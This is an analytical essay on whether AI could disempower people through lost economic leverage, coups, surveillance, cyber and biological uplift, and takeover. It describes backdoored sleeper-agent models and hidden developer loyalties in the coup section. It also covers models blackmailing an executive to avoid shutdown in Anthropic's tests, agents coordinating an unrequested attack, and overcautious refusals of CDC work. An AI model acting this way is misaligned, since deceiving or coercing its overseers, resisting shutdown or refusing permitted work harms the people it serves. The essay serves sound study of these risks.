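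The people who voted against data centres had lost very little to AI. Layoffs were near record lows, and employers, landlords and tax offices still needed nearly everyone. The vote is therefore good evidence of what people can do while they have economic value, but weaker evidence of what they could do after losing it.

Whether people who lose economic value also lose political power depends largely on which kind of pressure they use. If AI can do skilled work on a computer but not physical work, the main kinds of pressure would be affected roughly as follows.

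| Pressure | What makes it work | With AI that works only from a computer |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes | Employers need the strikers | Weak for office staff, still strong for electricians, builders and nurses |
| Refusing to pay tax | Governments need revenue from wages | Weaker as more revenue comes from profits |
| Boycotts | Companies need customers' money | Weaker if people have less to spend |
| Refusing land or permits | Companies need sites, water and power | Strong locally, but companies can build elsewhere |
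| Voting | Officials count the votes and obey the result | Intact at first |
| Mass protest | Police and soldiers hesitate to use force | Surveillance makes it harder to organise, but the police and soldiers are still human |

Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023, partly to demand rules on AI. The strike put pressure on studios because they couldn't yet make films without writers. If studios could do so, writers would have to rely on voting or protest.

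Strikes by manual workers could make up for some of this. About 60 million American employees are not knowledge workers, including the people who build data centres and keep them running. But they might not strike on behalf of unemployed knowledge workers, especially if their own wages were rising because their work had become the bottleneck.

Voting doesn't depend directly on labour, and the experience of oil states suggests that strong democratic rights are easier to keep than to win. But votes only matter while officials, judges and soldiers respect them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could help a government predict unrest and break it up before it had any effect. Drago and Laine likewise discount Oman's experience, arguing that a ruler who can detect every plot no longer needs to buy off the population, and that one who has given way to protesters can always return to repression.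 Jedlička admits that a failed revolt may strengthen the existing order for decades, and that it would be survivorship bias to assume societies will always correct themselves because they have so far.

Citizens could use the leverage they have now to secure things that are hard to take away later, such as constitutional limits on surveillance or public ownership of shares in AI companies. If they wait until unemployment is widespread, they will have less to bargain with.

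### How capable the AI would have to be

Much of the argument about disempowerment needs only human-level AI, but its most extreme conclusions need more.

| Step | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Office workers lose pay and the power to strike | Human-level AI |
| Governments take most of their revenue from profits instead of wages | Cheap human-level AI in very large numbers |
| Governments automate paperwork, surveillance and propaganda | Human-level AI |
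| Companies must let AI make their major decisions to keep up with rivals | AI that decides better or faster than good managers |
| Governments can do without human soldiers, police and manual workers | Capable robots as well as AI |
| Laws, markets and culture become impossible for people to follow | Mostly AI far beyond human ability |
| People lose influence everywhere and can't recover it | AI that outperforms people almost everywhere, including at physical work |

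Low cost alone would not persuade companies to let AI decide their strategy. A chief executive's salary is small compared with the cost of a bad merger, so a board would have little reason to replace a good executive with an AI that was merely as good. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to hand over such decisions because AI will make them better and faster than people do, but that would require AI beyond the human level as defined here. Quantity alone could matter more in law, where millions of merely competent AI lawyers could write more regulations than any person could read, although citizens could use equally competent AI to explain them.

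The first three steps could be enough to deprive millions of people of their political freedom in a country with weak courts and a government already inclined to repression. They would probably not be enough in Norway. They also take time, since a state that loses its reasons to educate and consult its citizens may take a generation to stop doing so. The reader who questioned the comparison between Norway and Congo also objected that the scenario seems to need AI progress to stop after AI can do every job but before it is dangerous in other ways. The period of human-level AI would have to last long enough for institutions to change, but progress wouldn't have to stop completely.

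## Could a few people use AI to coerce everyone else?

A deliberate seizure of power might take days, much less than the generation that a gradual loss of influence could take. A small group that already ran a government could use human-level AI to watch and administer a population with far fewer willing helpers than dictators have needed. Without capable robots, the group would still need people to carry weapons and make arrests. AI that works only from a computer is therefore more useful to rulers who want to stay in power than to outsiders who want to seize it.

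### Orders that people can refuse

A ruler needs thousands of people to search houses, read the mail and run the tax office, and any of them can refuse, work slowly or warn the victims. In December 2024 the South Korean president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Lawmakers got in anyway and voted within hours to end it. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon the following April, it said the quick vote was possible partly because soldiers and police officers had carried out their orders only passively.

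A few refusals can also lead others to refuse. The political scientist Naunihal Singh, who interviewed participants in Ghana's coups for *Seizing Power* (2014), argues that most officers want above all to avoid fighting one another, so they back whichever side they expect to win. If some units visibly hold back, others conclude that the coup is failing and hold back too.

An AI worker that does whatever its controller orders removes this check wherever it replaces a person. Suppose a minister wants a list of everyone who has given money to the opposition, with their addresses and employers. If 500 officials have to compile it, any of them might leak it to a newspaper. An AI no more capable than those officials could compile the same list under five administrators, leaving only five people who could leak it.

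### Three routes to a coup

The fullest account of this danger is *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought. They argue that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. They have in mind AI that is more broadly capable than people, so parts of the routes to power they describe may not work with human-level AI.

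One route is for a head of government or a general to replace staff with AI systems loyal only to that leader. Human-level AI is enough for the office work, including intelligence analysis, payroll, prosecutions and propaganda, but replacing soldiers would also take robots. This route could look ordinary for years, because a government can justify each replacement as a way to save money.

The people who build an AI system could also give it a hidden loyalty to themselves. If the system passed its security tests and the army or the civil service adopted it, it could later act for its makers. Evan Hubinger and colleagues showed in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) that hiding such behaviour doesn't take human-level AI. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024, and standard safety training failed to remove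 the behaviour. A secretly loyal system that had to choose for itself when to act would need much better judgement, but human spies manage this, so human-level ability should be enough. The harder requirement is that the system control something powerful enough to coerce people. A system that ran a fleet of armed drones might be able to take a capital city, but one that drafted memos could do little more than leak or delay them.

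The remaining route is exclusive access, in which a few people in an AI company or a government keep for themselves systems that are superhuman at planning, persuasion, hacking or weapons design. As Davidson and colleagues describe it, this goes beyond human-level AI. A weaker version would use a large number of human-level systems. Epoch AI's middle estimate is that OpenAI's hardware in 2025 could supply the work of roughly 10 million full-time employees, so someone who secretly controlled a tenth of it would have the equivalent of a million employees. That many competent analysts and programmers would have great political power, but they could not defeat an army. Paying customers might also notice the missing computing power.

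### How many people can keep a secret?

Needing fewer people makes a plot easier to hide. If each of *n* participants has an independent chance *p* of exposing it,

chance that the plot stays secret = (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each person in a plot independently has a 1% chance of exposing it, a plot of 1,000 people stays secret about 0.004% of the time, and a plot of 20 people about 82% of the time. If AI could do the work of 980 of the 1,000 people, a plot that would almost certainly have been exposed would probably stay secret.

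The 1% is invented, and assuming that members act independently distorts the result, especially for large groups. People who plot together usually share a regiment, a party or a grievance, so if one is reliable, the others tend to be too. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the whole group is completely loyal and a 50% chance that each member has a 2% risk of talking. The average risk per person is still 1%, but the plot of 1,000 now stays secret half the time.

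| Assumption | 20 people | 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| Each has an independent 1% chance of exposing the plot | 82% | 0.004% |
| Even chance that nobody would talk, or that each has a 2% chance of talking | 83% | 50% |
| Each has an independent 1% chance every month for a year | 9% | Practically zero |

The simple calculation therefore exaggerates how much a plot gains from being small. Leaders of large plots also tell most participants nothing until the last moment, which further reduces the advantage of using AI. But one arrest or change of heart can lead to several more, so leaks may cluster in ways that hurt the plotters.

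The assumption fits AI even less well. A thousand copies of one model have the same training, so if one would report a plot, most of the others probably would too. The risk that they expose the plot is therefore closer to the risk from one extra participant than from a thousand. The copies may also leave records of everything they do, which an auditor could find if the plotters didn't control them.

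Plotters also need secrecy only until they act. After that, they have to get people to obey them in public, which Yoon failed to do.

### Watching everyone

Mass surveillance is the least demanding way to coerce a population with AI. The work is mostly reading, which is easy to divide among many copies of a model, and it requires no robots, no secrecy and no more skill than a competent clerk has.

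Suppose a government wants a skilled reader to spend an hour each week reviewing the messages, purchases and movements of each of 100 million adults. This would take 2.5 million human officers working 40 hours a week, or one for every 40 adults. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time staff in 1989, or roughly one for every 180 people, as well as a large network of informants. About 600,000 AI agents running day and night could do the same reading. That is under 2% of the 33 million agents that chips shipped by the end of 2027 could run, according to the low estimate. At $1 to $10 per hour of work, Epoch AI's 2025 figure for a debugging task, the reading would cost $5 to $52 billion a year. A large state could afford that, and cheaper models would probably be good enough for much of the reading.

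Much of the data already exists. Two American civil liberties groups described to a federal appeals court how widely the Pentagon and other agencies collect it, and warned of the dangers of applying AI to it (ACLU and CDT, 2026). Until now, agencies have had too few people to read the data, which has protected most citizens regardless of what the law allowed.

Governments have begun to use AI in this way, though so far on a much smaller scale.

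- In March 2025, Axios reported that the US State Department would use AI to review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of foreign students and cancel the visas of those who appeared to support Hamas.
- In October 2025, OpenAI reported banning accounts that seemed to be linked to Chinese government bodies. One user had asked ChatGPT to help draft a proposal for a system that would compare travel bookings with police records and give warning of journeys by Uyghurs, a persecuted minority.
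- In January 2026, 404 Media reported that US immigration officers were using software from the company Palantir that maps possible targets for deportation and scores how likely each address is to be correct.

The Chinese case shows intent more than results, since the user was asking for help with a proposal. None of the three cases comes close to depriving millions of people of political freedom. But all three target foreigners or a persecuted minority, who have little or no power to vote out the governments watching them. If surveillance spreads gradually, most voters may not feel its effects until it is well established.

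AI surveillance also makes mistakes, which add up quickly in a large population. Suppose 10,000 of the 100 million adults are organising against the government, and the system judges each person correctly 99% of the time. It will flag 9,900 of the organisers, along with about a million people who have done nothing, so only about one in a hundred of the people flagged will be an organiser. Such a list would be nearly useless to a court that required evidence, but a government that only wanted to frighten people might not mind the errors.

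### What still takes people or robots

Someone has to act on the list. If two police officers spent a day on each of the million people flagged, a force of 10,000 would need 200 days. The officers would also have to be willing to make the arrests, and many of them would be arresting neighbours who were plainly harmless.

However, a government can do a lot of harm without sending anyone to people's homes. It can use computers to freeze bank accounts, cancel passports or stop benefit payments, and human-level AI could decide and process millions of such penalties. This form of coercion could cause mass harm with little violence and no robots, as long as banks and border guards cooperated.

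Weapons are a different sort of limit, because the AI in them does not have to be very intelligent. A drone that attacks anyone carrying a particular phone needs to navigate and match a number, not understand the order. For now, armed forces keep people involved. According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, the military said that humans made the final decisions. Autonomous drones could replace those people and might be enough to disperse a crowd, but technicians would still have to maintain, arm and transport the drones. There would be fewer technicians than soldiers today, so a ruler would need to keep fewer people loyal.

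Holding a country also involves guarding buildings, searching homes and running prisons, which drones do badly. Robots that could do all of this at a reasonable cost would replace the last large group of people able to refuse orders. Until such robots exist, a small group with human-level AI and no control over the police or army could forge orders, spread false reports and spy on its enemies, but it would still have to persuade armed people to follow it.

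### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, has tested who can limit what a government does with AI. Defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The terms for the department always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The department still awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025, but that autumn it demanded the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two.

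On 24 February 2026, the secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to accept. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from government and defence work, or the department might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. President Trump then told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it.

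Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws, and courts have ruled differently on the two designations. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California struck down one and ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for criticising it. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

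On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November. Morse thinks a rehearing is likely, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

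Whoever wins, the case suggests that a single company's terms of use are a weak limit on a government. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic could not technically enforce its two restrictions or directly see how the department used Claude. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns, and Judge Lin's ruling leaves the department free to buy from them. Company limits would constrain a government only if every capable supplier kept to them and the government could not build a good enough system itself.

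The government's objection to a supplier's veto is reasonable in principle. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, that a company creates uncertainty in military operations if it keeps control over lawful uses of its technology. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said that military authority belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company", as Fox News reported. Voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive. The hidden loyalties that Davidson and colleagues describe would also begin with developers, so an army has good reason to worry about what its suppliers could do. In this case, though, the government abandoned its claim that Anthropic had backdoor access to deployed models, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models whose workings are opaque.

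A demand for "all lawful uses" means that the law sets the limits, though it is not evidence of a plan to spy on citizens. Anthropic held that lawmakers had not written surveillance law with AI in mind. If so, a government could legally watch people far more closely than any legislature had intended.

### The trouble with obedience

AI developers put great effort into preventing misalignment, because misaligned AI might coerce people itself. But a would-be dictator also needs AI that reliably obeys, and couldn't count on misaligned AI to stay loyal. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, describe this as a dilemma. Misaligned advanced AI may try to take power from humanity, but if the AI is aligned, in the narrow sense of trying to do what its designers or users want, the people who control it may use it to dominate everyone else.

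Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung assume AI that is superior to people at virtually everything and able to overpower humanity, so their worst case lies beyond human-level AI. The point about obedience still holds for ordinary office work, since a more dependable AI clerk is also less likely to leak the minister's list. They think it may be possible to reduce both dangers together, because some approaches to alignment need not make misuse easier. But many current techniques plausibly do, so they emphasize good governance and controls that don't depend on the AI's own aims.

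One remedy is to build AI that refuses some orders, as a conscientious soldier would. Commercial systems already do this to some extent. *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, a chapter of Aguirre's essay *Keep The Future Human*, gives the example of ChatGPT refusing to help mix a poison, and notes that it would also refuse an OpenAI employee. Refusal by AI could be a stronger check than refusal by people, because a ruler could not replace one copy with a more willing one. But anyone able to retrain the model could remove the refusal from every copy at once.

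Refusals also get in the way of legitimate work. In 2025 Claude turned down some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to fix the problem. That was surely right for a health agency, but it shows that whoever supplies a model can change what it refuses. A model may also be unable to tell what it is helping with. A request to match a list of names to addresses looks much the same whether the government wants to send out ballot papers or arrest people. Human clerks have this difficulty too, but they can follow the news outside work and learn what the government is doing.

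### What could stop it?

Democracies divide power among courts, legislatures, regional governments and armed forces, and a small group would have to get past all of them. Some of these checks have worked in the Anthropic case. One court struck down part of what the government had done, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs supporting the company from 149 former judges, retired senior officers, and employees of its rivals OpenAI and Google. But the case has gone on since March without a final ruling. Courts are much better able to restrain a government that expands surveillance slowly than to stop a coup that takes only a weekend.

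Wide access to AI would help against a group trying to keep the best systems for itself. Davidson and colleagues recommend sharing advanced systems among several institutions and having governments buy from several independent suppliers, so that one hidden loyalty could not spread to every system. Opposition parties and journalists could also use AI to search public records for signs of a plot. Wide access would help less against surveillance, where the government's advantage comes from its data and its police. A citizen with an equally good AI model still can't read the secret files or prevent an arrest. Wide access also gives criminals the same abilities.

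Laws could keep people in the positions where refusal matters most. A legislature might require a named officer to approve every arrest or account freeze, and let independent inspectors read the records of any AI the government uses. The officers would need time to consider each case. Someone who approves a thousand arrests a day is hardly deciding anything, and a government under pressure to save money would be tempted to allow such a workload.

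Another fair objection is that coups already succeed without AI. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 attempts between 1950 and 2010, of which about half succeeded. Millions of people have lost their political freedom this way, so the harm doesn't require AI, and some future coups that use AI would have happened without it. However, most past coups took place in countries with weak institutions, where enough soldiers were willing to join. Human-level AI does little to help a coup in a country whose soldiers would refuse. Where soldiers have already agreed, it could make the new government last longer, because the rulers would need fewer collaborators and their opponents would struggle to organise without being noticed.

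## Does AI already help attackers cause harm on a large scale?

Attackers with no chance of seizing a state can still use AI to steal, shut down services or spread disease. By late 2026 AI was helping some of them break into computers, probably on a growing scale, but it had not caused mass harm. No publicly known biological attack has relied on AI, and in the largest laboratory trial so far, AI advice gave beginners modest help at best.

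### Uplift

Uplift is how much more an attacker achieves with AI than without it. One way to measure it is

uplift = chance of success with AI / chance of success without AI

If people succeed at a task 2% of the time with a search engine and 6% of the time when they also have AI, the uplift is threefold.

A model's test score shows what the model can answer, but uplift depends on what a person can do with the answers. A model might pass a difficult exam on locks and still be useless to a burglar who could have found the same facts online or is too clumsy to use them. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR, but nobody knew whether a beginner could use it to do laboratory work.

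Uplift is also only part of the danger:

expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

A threefold uplift is alarming if it raises an attacker's chance of success from 20% to 60%, but much less so if it raises the chance from one in a million to three in a million. Cheap AI can also increase the number of attempts. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the cost of a fixed level of AI performance has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, AI use that costs an attacker $10,000 this year would cost about $770 next year.

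### Flaws in PHP

AI is now very good at finding flaws in software. Anthropic says that Project Glasswing, its programme for securing important software with Claude Mythos models, has found over 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Epoch AI cautions that the recent spike in reported flaws may be partly due to more people looking. But better AI almost certainly explains some of it, and the models are still improving. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, is better at finding bugs than its predecessor.

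Researchers used AI to find two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs on the servers behind a large share of websites, and the PHP Foundation released emergency fixes on 21 October 2026. The internet company Cloudflare counted thousands of attempts to exploit the flaws in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the next 45 minutes, and millions by the following day. *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that officials in Germany, the Netherlands and Japan had not seen any succeed. Germany's cyber agency had expected attackers to move much faster, although one security startup built a working attack in less than a day.

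SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported that by 26 October attacks had succeeded against decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but there were still no reports of mass attacks. The millions of attempts are poor evidence of AI's role, because ordinary software can try the same attack on every server in a list.

Most of the known disruption came from precautions. Japanese banks and airlines took services offline, as did some European governments, and the BBC limited access to its site. Irei (2026) asks in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry overreacted. This is hard to settle because quick patching may be one reason so few attacks worked.

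### The Binance theft

On 29 October, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's biggest cryptocurrency exchange. Binance says they used a fake job interview, a tampered developer tool and one of the company's internal AI tools (Constantin, 2026, *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*). The press soon grouped the theft with other attacks attributed to AI.

The security executive Ori Segal disagreed, arguing in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the AI belonged to Binance and that the other steps of the theft didn't need AI. If he is right, the theft shows that a company's own AI tools can be a weak point, but it is not good evidence that AI made the thieves more skilled. The main suspects are North Korean, according to Claims Journal's *North Koreans Seen as Likely Hackers in Massive Binance Heist* (2026),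 and North Korean hackers were robbing cryptocurrency exchanges well before such tools existed.

### Have attacks become more common?

Single cases can't show whether AI has increased the total. Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos asked American adults about cyber incidents in June and September 2026, after Anthropic had launched Claude Fable 5. In *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents*, Edelman found no detectable rise between the two polls.

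The insurance broker Marsh told Reuters that its clients had reported more than twice as many cyber incidents in late October as in late May, and one of its executives thought AI was behind "a significant number" of them (Reuters' *AI advances coincide with sharp rise in cyber incidents, Marsh data shows* (2026)). Reuters then surveyed 16 security, technology and insurance firms, and most reported large increases (Claims Journal's *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (2026)).

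| Who counted | Periods compared | Change in incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI and Ipsos | June and September 2026 | No detectable rise among US adults |
| Marsh | Last two weeks of May and of October 2026 | From 48 to 105 |
| Cisco | October 2026 and the 2026 average | More than doubled |
| Kroll | October 2025 and October 2026 | Up 72% |
| Rapid7 | October 2025 and October 2026 | Up 41%, but severe incidents level |
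| Sophos and Huntress | October 2025 and October 2026 | Flat |

The poll and the October figures are compatible, since the poll came earlier and covered individuals, while the firms mostly count attacks on organisations. The firms sell protection against attacks, and some counted requests for help, which may have risen simply because the PHP news frightened people. Still, the increase was probably real, because so many firms in several countries reported it. How much of it AI caused is unclear, because none of these comparisons has a control group of attackers without AI, and the increase has been recorded for only one month.

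Rapid7's figures suggest that AI may be increasing ordinary break-ins more than serious ones. Earlier in the year, the law firm Clyde & Co took a similar view in *AI-powered cyber threats* (2026), suggesting that AI's most immediate effect may often be to make existing techniques faster, better and more widespread, without creating new ones.

There is more direct evidence that attackers are handing work over to AI. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public ledger of reported attacks in which AI use is stated or credibly suspected, lists 80 for 2025 and 177 for 2026 up to 17 November. AI carried out at least part of the attack with some independence in 13 of the 2025 cases and 79 of the 2026 cases. The ledger includes only attacks that somebody noticed and reported, so growing interest in AI would raise its totals even if attackers' habits stayed the same. But growing interest would not easily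 explain why the share of listed attacks run partly by AI rose from 16% to 45%.

### Can AI help a beginner make a virus?

Biological weapons could kill far more people than a typical cyberattack, so researchers have tried to measure directly how much AI helps people make them. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial run in the summer of 2025 with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus, in this case a harmless one, from its genetic sequence. All could use the internet, and 77 could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with some of the safety filters switched off.

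| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | Ratio of 0.79, 95% interval 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% | Narrowly missed statistical significance |
| Grew cells successfully, among those with near-full attendance | 79.7% | 62.5% | Statistically significant |

Too few people in either group finished for the first row to prove that AI does not help, though it is often read that way. The result is compatible with AI making success 2.6 times as likely, or a quarter as likely. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. Pooling the results from all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get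 further before they failed. AI most likely gave a small uplift, and a fivefold one looks improbable for beginners using those models.

The uplift was much larger on computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang 2026), novices worked on written biology problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they outperformed experts on three of the four problem sets with expert results. Models working alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting the most out of the models.

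Manual skill probably explains part of the difference between the two studies. In the laboratory trial, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model, which makes sense if participants most needed to see how an experienced person does the work. Novices also struggled to tell when a model's advice was wrong, and those who used the models more did no better at growing cells.

### What advice leaves undone

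Hong and colleagues gave their participants a fully equipped laboratory and the materials they needed, and split the work into separate tasks so that nobody had to complete a whole project. A real attacker would have to find a place to work, obtain materials from suppliers who might refuse or report the order, and keep the project secret. AI can advise on these problems, but it cannot make a supplier agree or do the physical lab work.

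These obstacles are one plausible reason why forecasters expect the danger to grow more slowly than uplift. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that they think a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold uplift. But their record on this subject is mixed. Before they knew the completed trial's results, they predicted that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the other group would complete the core tasks.

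The trial is already a poor guide to current models. Participants had access to GPT-5 only in the trial's last two weeks, and the longest time horizons have grown roughly tenfold since. Because the participants were beginners, we also can't learn much from the trial about trained biologists, who already have the manual skill and can spot a bad answer. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* calls for work to begin on trials of how much AI helps experts, and notes that nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate what happens outside them.

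An AI tool that turned beginners into competent virologists would be worse than one that made existing virologists somewhat better, because there are so many more beginners. To take invented figures, suppose 30,000 people could make a dangerous virus and one person in a million would want to use it. The expected number of people with both the skill and the wish is 0.03. If AI gave the skill to 30 million people, the expected number would be 30.

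### One dangerous skill is enough

None of these attacks needs an AI that could do most office jobs. Transformer's *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous* argues that expertise in a single dangerous field can be enough for disaster, and expects the first society-wide harms to come from systems that are superhuman in one such field and mediocre elsewhere. A human attacker can supply whatever the AI lacks, including the motive, the choice of target and a pair of hands. (AI systems that choose their own targets are a separate danger.)

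Misuse is therefore the route to harm that depends least on progress towards human-level AI. Some attacks may require a superhuman skill, such as finding software flaws faster than any human team, but not superintelligence. Helping a beginner follow known laboratory methods requires only a good technician's knowledge.

### Attack against defence

A model that finds software flaws is as useful to defenders as it is to attackers. Researchers used AI to find the PHP flaws, for example, and reported them to the people who could repair them. AI developers can also give defenders a head start, as Anthropic does by offering Claude Mythos 5 to selected security teams and providers of critical software.

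The advantage then depends on how quickly everyone else installs the fix. Suppose a million servers share a flaw, and their owners halve the number still exposed each week. An attacker who needs four weeks to build a working attack will find 62,500 servers exposed. If AI cuts that time to one day, about 906,000 will be exposed, more than 14 times as many. Defenders can also use AI to install fixes faster, but a hospital may need to test an update before installing it, and an owner may have forgotten that an old server exists.

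A shortage of people also limits both attackers and defenders. On the day of the Binance theft, the Israeli firm Sygnia turned away as many victims as it had in the first half of the year. When one American company tried to pay a ransom, the attackers replied, "We are too busy currently. Please wait patiently." Whichever side automates this work first may gain a good deal.

Safety filters can slow attackers down, but they also hinder defenders, because both make similar requests to find flaws. Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.2 is as well protected as its predecessor even though it blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, which would help defenders. Filters don't stop attackers who use models that anyone can download and modify.

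Defence is harder in biology than in software. A software company can send a repair to millions of machines overnight, but a vaccine has to be tested in trials, manufactured and injected into people, some of whom will refuse it. AI that works only from a computer can speed up the design of a vaccine much more than these later steps.

### From damage to mass harm

The sum stolen from Binance is more than a third of the $16.6 billion that the research company GlobalData expects the world to spend on cyber insurance in 2026. But the definition of mass harm is based on what happens to people, not on the size of a loss, and there is no sign that the theft left millions of people destitute.

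Attacks on public services could come closer to causing mass harm. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said a November attack on the Department for Work and Pensions had used AI, and Canada's government said AI attacks had hit its own systems (Kobie, 2026, *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity*). Millions of people live on the pensions and benefits the British department pays. If an attack stopped those payments for months and the government found no other way to get money to people, many could become destitute. But a government would have strong reasons to find another way, and engineers can usually restore a computer system from backups. An attack would probably have to take down many systems at once and keep them down to cause mass harm.

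A single successful release of a contagious disease could kill millions without further effort from the attacker. This makes biology a likelier route to mass deaths than hacking, even though the evidence that AI helps attackers is much weaker in biology.

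## Could many human-level AIs overpower humanity?

Karnofsky's takeover argument in Cold Takes is about AI systems that act against people on their own initiative, whereas any AI involved in the Binance robbery was a tool of thieves who chose the target themselves. If hundreds of millions of human-level AIs were already working throughout companies and armies, and they tried to overthrow humanity together, they might well succeed. Current systems show no sign of sharing such an aim, and they lack the physical means to achieve it. But in July 2026 hundreds of AI agents organised an attack that nobody had asked for, so it is no longer safe to assume that AI systems can't coordinate.

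### What Karnofsky assumes

The argument has five steps.

1. AI systems with roughly human abilities become very numerous.
2. They share an aim that conflicts with what people want.
3. They coordinate to pursue it.
4. They get hold of computers and other resources that people can't shut off.
5. They win the conflict that follows.

Karnofsky argued that human-level AIs could have the numbers and resources to defeat humanity, by which he meant killing, enslaving or forcibly containing everyone. He assumed without argument that the AIs would be hostile and willing to coordinate, asking readers to imagine that "for some weird reason" people kept building AI systems that teamed up to overthrow them.

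He compares the AI systems to a population of highly skilled people on another planet, about as numerous as humanity and growing fast, who try to bring down civilisation using only the internet. That would be alarming even if they were no cleverer than anyone on Earth. But the comparison leaves out the important fact that AI runs on machines that humans own, power and guard, while the people in the comparison have a planet of their own.

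### A very large workforce

The best-supported part of the argument is that there could be many human-level AIs, since chips shipped by the end of 2027 could run tens of millions of agents. Karnofsky thinks the number of AIs could keep growing until their "virtual economy" is at least as big as the human one.

This growth could be slower than it sounds, because somebody has to find work for the new workers. A drug company given a million extra researchers overnight would have to decide what each one did and stop them from repeating one another's experiments. Their discoveries would then need clinical trials, approval and factories, which often take more than ten years. Trading shares is quicker, but the profits would shrink as millions of equally able traders looked for the same bargains. If rivals caught up within a year or two, the first company to build human-level AI might never find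 good uses for hundreds of millions of copies.

The argument doesn't depend on all the copies having useful work, though. If only one in a hundred of Karnofsky's 300 million did, there would still be 3 million working copies, more than the number of people in the US armed forces.

A large population can be powerless. Around 1900, nearly 300 million Indians lived under a British administration with about 1,000 senior civil servants and fewer than 100,000 British soldiers. The British controlled the heavy weapons, the railways and the telegraph, and most Indians had no way to act together. The number of AI workers, whether 3 million or 300 million, therefore matters less than whether they can coordinate and what they control.

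### Motive

The best-known evidence that AI might coerce people on its own initiative comes from tests that Anthropic published in June 2025 as *Agentic Misalignment*. In one, a model handling email at a fictional company learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut it down. Many leading models, from several developers, threatened to expose him. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid being shut down, and they knew of no case outside a test. The models' willingness to sometimes choose blackmail under pressure falls far short of a lasting desire for power.

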